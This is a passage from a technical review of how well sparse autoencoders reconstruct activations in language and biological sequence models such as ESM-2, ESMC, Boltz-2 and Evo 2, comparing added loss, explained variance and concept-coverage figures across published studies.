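The size of the added loss can hint at which positions the researchers scored. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, report that SAEs with fewer than 10 active features add about 2.5–3.0 nats when spliced into ESM2-3B. In the example above, losing all information adds 1.8 nats on masked residues and 2.9 on visible ones. The reported figures therefore fit scoring on visible residues better, although masked residues could also produce them if the disrupted model does worse than guessing. If Parsan and colleagues did score visible residues, the near-zero added loss they found above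 100 active features is mainly evidence that the SAE preserves each residue's identity.

Scoring masked residues avoids most of the problem. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how well ESM2 and ESMC predict a protein by masking 15% of its residues and scoring only those, and a researcher could do the same with a reconstruction spliced in. But an SAE trained only on unmasked proteins has not been trained on the activations of mask tokens, so it may reconstruct them worse than ordinary ones. Part of the added loss would then come from this mismatch between the SAE's training data and the test.

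Another option is to leave the protein unmasked and replace the model's output stage. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024) trained a small network to predict ESM2-650M's amino acid probabilities at every position from the model's activations on the unmasked protein. Giving such a network reconstructions instead of activations could test whether the reconstructions keep the contextual information, without using mask tokens.

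Copying can also make masked scoring unreliable. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) tested 1,000 protein domains, each with a copy of itself appended. ESM2 predicted every masked residue with almost complete certainty because it could read the answer from the other copy. CARP, a masked model that uses convolutions instead of a transformer, behaved very differently. Natural proteins also contain repeats, so splicing tests should exclude the most repetitive proteins or score them separately.

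### Converting added loss into compute or model size

It is hard to judge whether 0.048 nats is a lot. Gao and colleagues proposed expressing added loss as the amount of pretraining compute that a model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. Loss usually falls with compute $C$ along a curve close to $L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to a family of models. Setting $L(C')$ equal to the spliced loss and solving gives

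$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L(C)-E}{L(C)-E+\Delta\text{CE}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the intact model's loss is 1 nat above $E$ and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an added loss of 0.048 nats corresponds to a model trained with 63% of the compute, and an added loss of 0.26 nats to one trained with 10%. Because of the exponent $1/\alpha$, small added losses correspond to large reductions in compute, and the result is sensitive to the fitted value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the first figure drops from 63% to 39%.

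The best-known estimate is from Gao and colleagues, for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. These 2024 figures cover one SAE on one layer of a model that is now old, but they remain useful because they show how different the same substitution can look under two measures.

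The increase in loss can instead be expressed as an equivalent reduction in model size. In the Pythia family of open language models, the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter versions differ in average loss by roughly 0.3 nats on their training text. An SAE that adds 0.3 nats to the larger model's loss therefore raises it to that of a model about one-seventh the size.

Models with the same average loss can have different abilities. The spliced GPT-4 may have kept most of GPT-4's abilities and lost a few completely, whereas a model trained with a tenth of the compute would probably be somewhat worse at nearly everything.

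For protein models, the conversion also requires both losses to be calculated on the same kind of residue. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* trained ESM-2-type models of many sizes and calculated their loss only on masked residues. Added loss measured on visible residues can't be placed on a loss curve based on masked residues.

### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

Unexplained variance and added loss often rise and fall together across similar SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed the number of active features (L0) and varied only the width, added loss closely followed a power law in the squared error. This relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. It also differed between types of SAE, with TopK SAEs adding less loss than others at the same squared error.

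In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee reported a more worrying discrepancy. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions over 2 million tokens. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the reconstruction was, so that both substitutes had the same squared error. He measured the effect by KL divergence, which compares all the modified model's predicted probabilities with those of the intact model. Added loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can be zero even if the two models assign different probabilities to every other token.

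The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and the gap in added loss was similar. The gap persisted when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, so errors building up across positions couldn't explain it. Shrinkage of the reconstructions didn't explain it either. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model had learned. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was smaller, at 0.9 to 1.7.

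However, the random points were a weak comparison. A direction chosen uniformly at random in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space has much of its length in a subspace where activations hardly vary, and later layers may make little use of that subspace. An SAE's error is the part of a real activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it lies more in the directions that the model uses.

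Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had already tried more realistic directions. They moved an activation towards either another real activation or a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The model's output changed sooner when they moved it towards a real activation. But both directions subtract the original activation, which is harmful in itself. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two other activations, either real or simulated with matching covariance. The difference in effect between real and simulated directions then nearly disappeared, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result.

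Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. They confirmed that reconstructions do far more damage than uniformly random points, but found that errors along their new directions did about as much damage as the reconstructions. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably at other layers, so the question isn't completely settled. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) adds evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards activations it could produce than to random ones.

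SAE errors look normal against the better baseline, but they still reduce performance. An SAE error does about as much damage as adding a piece of the difference between the activations of two unrelated inputs, scaled to the same length. This result is more likely if the errors contain the same sort of content as the activations than if they are noise. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map can predict part of the error from the activation, and that both this part and the remainder add loss roughly in proportion to their size.

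An average over ordinary text can also hide a complete failure on one task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined how Gemma-2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across an intervening clause. Removing the error terms from the components responsible destroyed performance on the task. Restoring a small group of features from later layers fully recovered it, so the information the errors supplied was apparently available as ordinary features in those layers, though someone reading only the earlier layer's inventory would have missed it.

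### Better loss from a worse reconstruction

End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence, because training moves the error into directions that barely affect the output. When they lengthened these errors beyond their natural size, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is 82, so errors of this kind can be surprisingly large before they change the output much.

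Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, got a similar separation without training on predictions. Much of the activation at one layer is carried over from an earlier layer, so they fitted a linear map with an offset from each selected layer to the next and trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map couldn't predict. To rebuild the full activation, they applied the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and added the later SAE's output.

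Poduval and colleagues' SAEs explained 78.0–86.4% of the variance on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, depending on the number of active features, compared with 82.3–90.2% for ordinary SAEs. Yet their SAEs increased the model's loss less than ordinary SAEs did when reconstructions of the clean activations replaced the activations at all four layers. With 320 active features per layer, the loss rose from 2.260 nats for the intact model to 2.398. Compared with the losses of Pythia models of different sizes, this increase of 0.138 nats very roughly brings the 1.4-billion-parameter model down to the level of one with 600 million.

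The comparison may unfairly favor the new method, though. If each replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, the last one determines the output. The new method can use features from all four layers for that last reconstruction, while an ordinary SAE uses only features from its own layer. In a harder test, each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had altered. Ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and the new ones did better with 160 and 320.

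A spliced model can even predict better than the intact one. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a single SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they calculated which layer's activation contributed most to the prediction of the next token and reconstructed only that activation. With 64 active features, their SAE and a standard TopK SAE compared as follows:

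| | ScopeSAE | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss (nats) | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Normalised squared error | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 495 | 109 |

Loss recovered was 103%. The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which could inflate this result. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, the added loss was still −0.21. Ordinary SAEs with the same choice of layer had an added loss of +0.08, so that choice alone doesn't explain the negative added loss.

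They attribute this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that interfere with the prediction. They split the reconstruction error into a component along the direction that most affects the correct token's probability and a perpendicular component. Adding back the perpendicular component raised the loss by 0.33 nats, while adding back the other lowered it by 0.11. When they retrained the decoder to match the intact model's predictions, the KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, but the added loss rose to +0.07, so the improvement disappeared.

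The improvement may be partly specific to this setting. The reported losses imply that the intact model had a loss of about 3.98 nats, equivalent to choosing among more than 50 equally likely tokens, so there was a lot of room for a change to help. An activation also supplies information to later positions, which its effect on the next token doesn't capture. Negative added loss therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is complete. In this case, the squared error was nearly twice that of the TopK SAE, and the predictions were much further from the original model's.

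Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of individual features add up when several change together, which neither FVU nor added loss was designed to show. They removed different subsets of a prompt's most active features, usually chosen from the top 16, and measured a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. They then fitted a model in which each feature has a fixed effect and the effects add. Their additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that this model does not explain.

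Across six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, FVU was almost uncorrelated with how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a subset would strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The correlations for three behaviours were between −0.11 and −0.01. FVU's correlations with the additivity residual were higher, between 0.27 and 0.43.

The design partly explains the contrast. The residual measures how badly the additive model fits and is then used to predict that same model's mistakes, so some correlation was likely. Ma and colleagues also left the reconstruction error in place, as *InterPLM* does when it changes a feature to steer a protein model. This isolates the effect of the chosen features, but it limits how much FVU can affect the result. Their result is good evidence that an SAE with a low FVU may still have features whose joint effects are hard to predict. They didn't test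 how much of the model's behaviour depends on what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

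## Reported figures for protein models

Researchers who train SAEs on protein models describe the features at length but publish much less about what the SAEs miss. The table below gives figures for six sets of SAEs. Its only exact values for explained variance are for the smallest ESM-2 model and come from *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026). "Dimensions" is the number of values in one activation. The InterPLM row follows the 2024 preprint, and the ESMC row follows Biohub's documentation.

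| Source | Model and layer | Dimensions | Training data | Width | L0 | Variance explained | Effect of splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InterPLM* | ESM-2 8M, layers 1–6 | 320 | 5 million UniRef50 proteins | 10,240 | not reported | not reported | 98.4–100% of loss recovered |
| Setlur and colleagues | ESM-2 8M, layer 2 | 320 | 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins | 10,240 | 335 | 92.0% | 99.29% of loss recovered |
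| | layer 4 | 320 | same | 10,240 | 252 | 92.1% | 99.34% |
| | layer 6 | 320 | same | 10,240 | 727 | 96.4% | 100.00% |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2 3B, layer 18 | 2,560 | 10 million UniRef50 proteins | 20,480 | varied | not reported | 2.5–3.0 nats added below L0 of 10, near 0 above 100 |
| | ESM-2 3B, layer 36 | 2,560 | same | not stated | not stated | not reported | ESMFold error 3.2 Å, against 2.9 Å |
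| *ProtSAE* | ESM-2 15B, layer 35 | 5,120 | about 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins | 30,000–40,000 | 50–1,000 | plotted only | plotted only |
| Migliorini and colleagues | Boltz-2, layers 33 and 64 | 384 per position, 128 per pair | 40,000 protein–ligand complexes | 16,384 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Biohub | ESMC 300M, 600M and 6B, every layer | 2,560 for 6B | not given | 8,192–131,072 | 16–512 | not given | not given |

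L0, the number of features active at once, is hard to interpret without the number of dimensions in the activation. Any 320 linearly independent directions can rebuild a 320-number activation exactly if their strengths can be negative. Setlur and colleagues' SAEs use 252 to 727 features per residue for activations of that size, so two of the three use more numbers than the activation contains. They are sparse only relative to their width, the total number of features. Biohub's main SAE for ESMC 6B uses 64 features for 2,560 dimensions. The 92–96% explained variance of Setlur and colleagues' SAEs is therefore almost no guide to how well the ESMC SAE reconstructs its activations.

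The 92% is also a share of total variance, which leaves 8% unexplained. An error of that size is about 28% of the activation's distance from the average. Setlur and colleagues don't report how much of the variance lies on the first principal component. If that component held half the variance and the SAE reconstructed it perfectly, content FVU would be about 16%.

### ESM-2 8M

In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou trained 20 SAEs for each of the model's six layers and kept one per layer. Loss recovered was 99.6%, 99.3%, 99.0%, 98.4%, 99.3% and 100%, from the first layer to the last. They used this score only to narrow the range of training settings. To choose the final SAEs, they took 135 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a hand-curated protein database, found the feature that best matched each concept, and kept the SAE with the highest average match in each layer.

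Selecting SAEs by how well they do on known concepts is a sensible way to get a useful inventory, but it affects what anyone can infer from a missing feature. The selected SAEs' success on those concepts probably overstates how often they would find a concept that wasn't used in the selection. This matters for anyone who wants to use the same concepts as positive controls.

Up to 2,548 features per layer in the final inventories matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Across all layers, features matched 143 of 433 concepts and neurons matched 15. A match means an F1 score above 0.5, where F1 combines precision (how often the concept is present when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the concept is present). Simon and Zou calculated precision by residue but recall by domain, so a domain counts as fully recalled if the feature activates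 anywhere inside it. One of their features activates on only two residues of each tyrosine recombinase domain, so its recall is 0.011 by residue and 1.0 by domain. The adjusted score is fairer to narrow features, but a feature can score well by marking that a domain is present, even if the inventory doesn't represent everything the model computes about that domain.

Across layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The remaining features are unlabelled, but they don't count as unexplained variance, or "dark matter". For a sample of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write descriptions and then predict each feature's peak activation on other proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, so many of the unmatched features could get a usable label.

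The labelling rate depends heavily on the standard used, because a label can be statistically significant and still predict a feature's activity poorly. Setlur and colleagues, whose SAEs have the same width as InterPLM's and follow much of its code, found a statistically significant annotation for 87–95% of features. Most of these annotations described the local shape of the protein's backbone. Among the features with a significant shape annotation, only 5–18% had a precision–recall score above 0.3 (chance is about 0.01).

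Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a version of ESM-2 8M with shuffled weights. These SAEs had no features for the more complex Swiss-Prot concepts, but they had hundreds that each closely tracked a single amino acid. The control is good evidence that the concept features depend on what the model learned. It also shows that amino acid identity survives even when the weights are shuffled, so an SAE can recover it very easily.

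### How much of the loss recovered comes from visible residues

Recovering identity this easily is a problem if the loss covers residues the model can see. Neither InterPLM nor Setlur and colleagues state whether they masked the residues they scored, but Setlur and colleagues give enough numbers for a good guess. With reconstructions in place of the original activations, the loss was 0.459 nats at layer 2, 0.461 at layer 4 and 0.434 at layer 6. Layer 6 recovered 100.00% of the loss, so the intact model's loss must also be about 0.434 nats, assuming all three layers used the same test proteins.

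A loss of 0.434 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 65% for the correct residue. A model with 8 million parameters couldn't predict hidden residues nearly that well. The figure does fit visible residues. If a model gives the correct residue a probability $c$ from context alone, the standard masking procedure makes its best probability for a visible residue

$$p = \frac{1.05\,c}{c + 0.05}$$

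Setting $p$ to 0.65 gives a $c$ of about 8%, only a little better than the 5% expected from uniform guessing. That is believable for such a small model.

Zero ablation raises the loss above the 3.0 nats of a uniform guess among 20 amino acids, which widens the scale used to judge reconstructions. At layer 4, reconstructions add 0.027 nats to the loss, which is 0.66% of the gap between the intact and the ablated model. The gap is therefore about 4.1 nats and the ablated loss about 4.5. The same calculation for layer 2 gives an ablated loss of about 4.0.

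An SAE that preserved only the identity of each residue would have a loss of 0.644 nats on visible residues. Here it would add 0.21 nats and recover 94–95% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale. It might do better at an early layer, because later layers could rebuild some of the context from the identities. An inventory of 20 amino acids could therefore score near the top of the scale, and the published scores of 98.4–100% all fall within the last few points.

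On this estimate, context lowers the intact model's loss by 0.21 nats, and Setlur and colleagues' SAEs lose 12–13% of that improvement at layers 2 and 4. InterPLM's layer 4 SAE, which recovers 98.4% of the loss, would lose about 31% of the improvement if the gap there is also 4.1 nats. These percentages are rough, because the formula treats every residue as equally predictable and the two groups used different proteins, but they are a better guide to the missing content than "99% recovered".

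At the last layer, Setlur and colleagues' SAE leaves 3.6% of the variance unexplained without measurably increasing the protein model's loss. Only the output stage follows this layer, and it needs little more than the information for predicting the residue at the same position. An unchanged loss therefore doesn't show whether the SAE preserves information that other software, such as a structure predictor, might extract from the activation.

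Simon and Zou tested whether features affect the model's output, adding the reconstruction error back so that it wouldn't affect the result. They raised three features on a single glycine. These features activate on every third residue in collagen-like proteins, where glycine repeats at that spacing. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at a masked position three residues further on. Features that responded to glycine in general affected only the residue where they were raised. This is convincing evidence that the periodic features carry information about the repeat. It doesn't show that the reconstruction alone would support the same prediction, because the part of the activation it misses was still present.

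### Why added loss doesn't convert to an ESM-2 size

The published perplexities for ESM-2 models are for masked residues, and the figures above almost certainly aren't. Although perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the two sets of figures therefore can't reliably be used to find which smaller ESM-2 model has the same loss as a larger one with reconstructions in place.

Differentiating the formula for $p$ shows that a small rise in loss on visible residues corresponds to a rise $1.05/(1.05-p)$ times as large on masked ones. With $p$ at 0.65, the factor is about 2.6. Setlur and colleagues' rise of 0.027 nats would become roughly 0.07, so placing the original figure on a curve of masked losses would greatly underestimate the damage. In any case, the 8M model is the smallest released ESM-2, so there is no smaller one to match.

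ESM-2 3B would be a better candidate for matching added loss to a smaller model, because it has several smaller relatives. Parsan and colleagues measured its added loss on 10,000 held-out proteins, but they describe the useful part of their curve only as "close to zero". Below 10 active features, the added loss is too large for any released model to be an informative match. A valid conversion needs an exact added loss, measured on masked residues from the same kind of proteins as the perplexities.

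### Structure prediction from reconstructed activations

Parsan and colleagues also tested whether reconstructions preserve the information that ESMFold uses to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from the activations of ESM-2 3B. ESMFold normally uses activations from every layer, so they first removed all but those of the last layer, 36, and then replaced these with their reconstruction. They measured RMSD, the root-mean-square distance between matching backbone atoms after aligning two structures. The test proteins came from CASP14, a structure prediction competition.

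| Comparison | RMSD (Å) |
|---|---|
| Experiment and normal ESMFold | 3.1 ± 2.5 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with layer 36 only | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with reconstructed layer 36 | 3.2 ± 2.6 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with no ESM-2 activations | 15.1 ± 5.9 |
| ESMFold with original and with reconstructed layer 36 | 3.1 ± 4.4 |

The ± values must be standard deviations across proteins. Parsan and colleagues excluded any protein on which normal ESMFold was off by more than 10 Å, so its errors on the remaining proteins lie between 0 and 10 Å. If 2.5 were a standard error, the standard deviation over the 17 proteins would exceed 10 Å, which is impossible for values in that range.

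The reconstruction preserves most of what the structure predictor uses, since removing the activations raises the error to 15.1 Å. It is much harder to tell from 17 proteins whether it preserves everything. The difference between 2.9 and 3.2 Å is far smaller than the spread in errors, although most of that spread arises because some proteins are harder to predict than others. A protein-by-protein comparison would remove much of the spread, but the size of the loss it could detect depends on how closely the two sets of errors are correlated. A test on 17 proteins would have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of accuracy of about 1.1 Å if the correlation were 0.8, or about 0.65 Å if it were 0.95. The experiment can therefore rule out a collapse in accuracy but not a modest decline.

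The bottom row is more informative than the average accuracy. RMSD can't be negative, so a standard deviation well above the mean implies a very uneven distribution. Thirteen proteins that moved by 0.7 Å and four that moved by 10.8 Å would give almost exactly these figures. If ESMFold's original predictions for those four were already poor, replacing them with other poor predictions would hardly change the average distance from experiment. The real distribution may be different, but the reconstruction must have changed some structures a lot. Anyone looking for missing content should examine those proteins.

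The selection of proteins also limits the result. Parsan and colleagues started with 34 targets and dropped half of them, removing the longest and those that ESMFold got badly wrong. ESMFold handles most of the remaining proteins well, and the reconstruction could do worse on unusual families. Parsan and colleagues also found that 8 to 32 active features were enough for reasonable structures, but at layer 18 they needed about 100 to bring the added loss close to zero. The tests used different layers and outputs, so an SAE that passes one could still fail the other.

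### Concept coverage mixes limits of the model and the SAE

With a width of 20,480 and 100 active features, Parsan and colleagues' TopK and Matryoshka SAEs for ESM-2 3B each had a matching feature for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. In a Matryoshka SAE, nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own. For the smaller ESM-2 8M, the TopK SAE matched 95 concepts and the Matryoshka SAE matched 72.

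Parsan and colleagues found 72 concepts in ESM-2 8M with one type of SAE and 95 with another, so the second type revealed at least 23 concepts that the first missed. InterPLM's count of 143 for the same model also suggests that these inventories are incomplete, although it pools six layers and uses a somewhat different list of 433 concepts. Many of the concepts missing from one of Parsan and colleagues' 8M inventories must therefore be in the model.

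Some of the gap between the models is probably real. The SAEs for the 3B model had the better match on about 400 concepts, with an average F1 gain of 0.25, much more than the choice of SAE type accounts for. This was despite the limit of 100 features being tighter for 2,560 dimensions than for 320. The comparison therefore supports the general claim that the larger model represents these concepts more clearly, but not that the smaller model lacks any particular concept.

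Coverage also varies with the kind of concept. On the 3B model, the SAEs matched about 76% of protein domains but only 5 or 6 of 37 short motifs. The low motif count could mean that ESM-2 3B represents little information about motifs. It could equally be because a motif covers very few residues, so learning a feature for it does little to lower the SAE's average squared error. Parsan and colleagues add that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, and a count from one training run doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs.

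*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* trained SAEs on the residual stream of ESM-2 and found both generic features and features specific to one protein family. SAEs are most likely to miss the family-specific features, because a family that makes up 0.01% of the training proteins barely affects the average reconstruction error.

### Function information that SAEs lose

*ProtSAE* tests more directly than the scores so far whether an SAE discards biological information that the model has, because it compares SAE features with the original activations on the same task. Classifiers used either ESM-2 15B's activations or SAE features to predict a protein's entries in Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of protein functions, processes and locations within the cell. All the SAEs had the same sparsity. AUC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. AUPR, another ranking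 score, puts more weight on rare positives.

| Input to the classifier | AUC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE with an L1 penalty | 0.511 | 0.340 |
| TopK SAE | 0.565 | 0.379 |
| Original activations (linear probe) | 0.751 | 0.522 |
| ProtSAE | 0.797 | 0.487 |

The classifier trained on the original activations does far better than the one trained on TopK features. This suggests that the SAE discards much of what ESM-2 15B represents about function, or at least makes it much harder to use. Some of the gap could also come from fitting a classifier to 30,000 or 40,000 features with only about 50,000 training proteins.

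ProtSAE closes most of the gap by using the labels during training. It reserves some features for named concepts and trains their detectors to predict those concepts, while the remaining features learn from reconstruction alone. This improves the inventory for concepts that someone has already listed, but it can't help with unlisted ones, which are the usual subject of claims that an unfamiliar capability is absent.

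An additional experiment shows that better reconstruction can come with worse concept detection. The reserved detectors are normally trained only on the labels. When they were also trained on the reconstruction objective, loss recovered improved slightly but AUC fell sharply. Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction score would have favoured the version that was worse at finding known functions.

### Pair representations in Boltz-2

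Migliorini and colleagues give no reconstruction error for PairSAE, but its design alone guarantees some. PairSAE rebuilds Boltz-2's vector for a pair of positions $i$ and $j$ by adding a contribution from each:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}}\mathbf{h}_i + D^{\text{col}}\mathbf{h}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ are the feature strengths at the two positions, the $D$ matrices hold the features' directions, and $\mathbf{b}$ is an offset. Whatever the features are, this formula forces

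$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{13}+\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{24}=\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{14}+\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{23}$$

Suppose one number in the pair vector is 1 when two residues touch and 0 when they don't. Residue 1 touches 3 and residue 2 touches 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 2 doesn't touch 3. The values for the touching pairs sum to 2 and those for the other pairs sum to 0. The formula forces these sums to be equal, so no choice of features can reproduce them. Its best fit is 0.5 for all four pairs, which explains none of the variance. PairSAE can record that a residue tends to have contacts, but information about *which* residues touch will often end up in the error, even with a wider dictionary.

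The features found in Boltz-2 match known biology fairly well. Those from layers 33 and 64 reached an F1 of at least 0.5 on 29% and 24% of concepts, respectively, when scored by position, and on 53% and 50% when scored by whole complex. The comparison figures for ESM-2 650M, 0.8% and 20%, are for individual neurons rather than autoencoder features, so they don't show that Boltz-2 has learned more than ESM-2.

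Migliorini and colleagues also fitted a linear model that predicts Boltz-2's binding estimates from each feature's highest value in a complex. On new complexes, it explained 53% of the variation with layer 64 features and 37% with layer 33 features. The unexplained variation doesn't measure reconstruction error. With layer 64 features, the linear model explained 82% of the variation on the 980 training complexes, so much of the shortfall on new complexes comes from overfitting and from a test set with more strong binders. Using only the highest value also discards information about where each feature was active.

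### The ESMC dictionaries

The ESMC inventory has by far the widest reach in this section. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) dates the release to 27 May 2026 and describes an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the atlas uses about 16,000 features from ESMC 6B, and an automated pipeline describes each one by mapping it onto known biology from protein databases. This labels the features far more completely than InterPLM's match to Swiss-Prot. But the pipeline can't describe anything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it may give a feature for unfamiliar biology the name of the closest familiar concept.

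*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports using SAE features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. Given only a list of the 64 strongest features in each protein, the classifier picked the right class 78.9% of the time, close to the 80.5% for BLASTp, the standard search for similar sequences. Adding the features' strengths raised this to 85.6%. Hu and colleagues didn't run the same classifier on ESMC's original activations, so their results show that the features are useful for classifying enzymes, but not how much information the SAE lost.

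Biohub's documentation gives no reconstruction figures, but the release makes them unusually easy to obtain. For each of the three ESMC models, Biohub published 30 SAEs on identical activations from one layer at about three-quarters of the depth. They cover every combination of six L0 values (16 to 512) and five widths (8,192 to 131,072). Anyone with the weights could measure total FVU, content FVU and added loss on masked residues for all 30, and do the same for a single protein family.

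## Reported figures for genomic and single-cell models

Reconstruction figures are even scarcer for DNA models than for protein models. The exceptions in this section are two gene-expression models, for which Ihor Kendiukhov published the explained variance at every layer. None of the sources for the SAEs in the table report added loss.

| Model and layers | Dimensions | Width | L0 | Reported reconstruction |
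|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 7B, layer 26 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 64 | error about 25% of a zero baseline, on short reads only |
| METAGENE-1, layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 64 | squared error, without the variance |
| HyenaDNA (small), layer 3 | 256 | 8,192 | not reported | not reported |
| Geneformer, layers 0–17 | 1,152 | 4,608 | 32 | 76.8–85.3% of variance |
| scGPT, layers 0–11 | 512 | 2,048 | 32 | 85.7–93.5% of variance |

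### Evo 2

Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained their BatchTopK SAE on a billion nucleotide positions, half from bacteria and archaea and half from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and protists). The metrics in their methods section are how often and how strongly each feature activates on the *E. coli* genome and on a stretch of human chromosome 17. These describe the SAE's features but don't measure what it misses. Goodfire also reports a better training loss than for a ReLU SAE but gives no numbers. A ReLU SAE's training loss normally includes the sparsity penalty, so the two losses may not measure the same thing. The page for the released weights, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, has no metrics.

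Without a reconstruction figure, someone who finds no feature for a particular regulatory element can't tell whether Evo 2 failed to learn it or the SAE failed to reconstruct it. The SAE is more likely to fail on the long stretches between genes, because the eukaryotic half of its training data came from gene-rich regions of 16 species.

The choice of layer also limits the inventory. Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked most interesting on first inspection. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared Evo 2 SAE features with the raw activations on 55 tests of human genome annotations. The features were more interpretable in 42 tests, and those from intermediate layers did particularly well. In the other 13, the SAE had no advantage, so searching only its features could understate how clearly Evo 2 represents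 those concepts.

Anyone with the released weights could measure the added loss. It would be easier to interpret than for ESM-2, because Evo 2 predicts the next nucleotide and can't copy it from the input. The losses are on a much smaller scale, though, since guessing uniformly among four nucleotides gives a loss of only ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. If a model had a loss of 1.10 nats on some genome, it would improve on uniform guessing by 0.29 nats, and an SAE that added 0.05 nats would remove about a sixth of that improvement.

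### Evo 2 features and supervised probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained probes on layer 26 of Evo 2 to find antibiotic resistance genes in metagenomic data, which is DNA from all the organisms in a sample. They paired each of 2,229 resistance genes with another gene from the same genome, nearly always of similar length and composition, so that the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising the species.

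A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole region reached an AUC of 0.888. A second probe that learned how much to weight each position reached 0.977. The linear probe's AUC was 0.898 on simulated short reads of roughly 300 nucleotides and 0.833 for finding genes that help bacteria cause disease.

Guntoro and colleagues also searched Goodfire's SAE for related features. Features 10921 and 30695 were more active on genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, than on other resistance genes. Guntoro and colleagues judged the probes more consistent overall but give no AUC for any SAE feature. They also note that the comparison was uneven because they trained the probes on the target data but used an existing SAE.

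The probes are good evidence that layer 26 contains information about resistance in an easily readable form. They don't show that the SAE lost it. A linear probe could answer that question without any retraining, because its score is a weighted sum. With weights $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

Scoring the reconstruction and the error separately would show how much of the resistance signal each one carries.

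Guntoro and colleagues give one reconstruction figure. On short reads, the SAE's "L2 reconstruction error" was about 25% of the error from returning a vector of zeros. The SAE therefore misses about 6% of the squared length if that is a ratio of lengths, or about 25% if it is a ratio of squared lengths. Neither number is an FVU, because the baseline is zero rather than the mean activation. If the mean activation made up half of the squared length, the FVU would be about 12.5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

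Guntoro and colleagues suspect that the SAE reconstructs short reads worse than ordinary genomes because it was trained on sequences of 16,384 nucleotides. They report the ratio only for short reads, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### METAGENE-1

In an April 2026 hackathon project, *Sparse Autoencoder Interpretability of the METAGENE-1 Genomic Foundation Model*, Jain, Jackson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders with the same width and sparsity to a model of genetic sequences from wastewater. The mean squared error was about 0.00012 at layers 8 and 16, 0.00013 at layer 24, and 0.00005 at the last layer.

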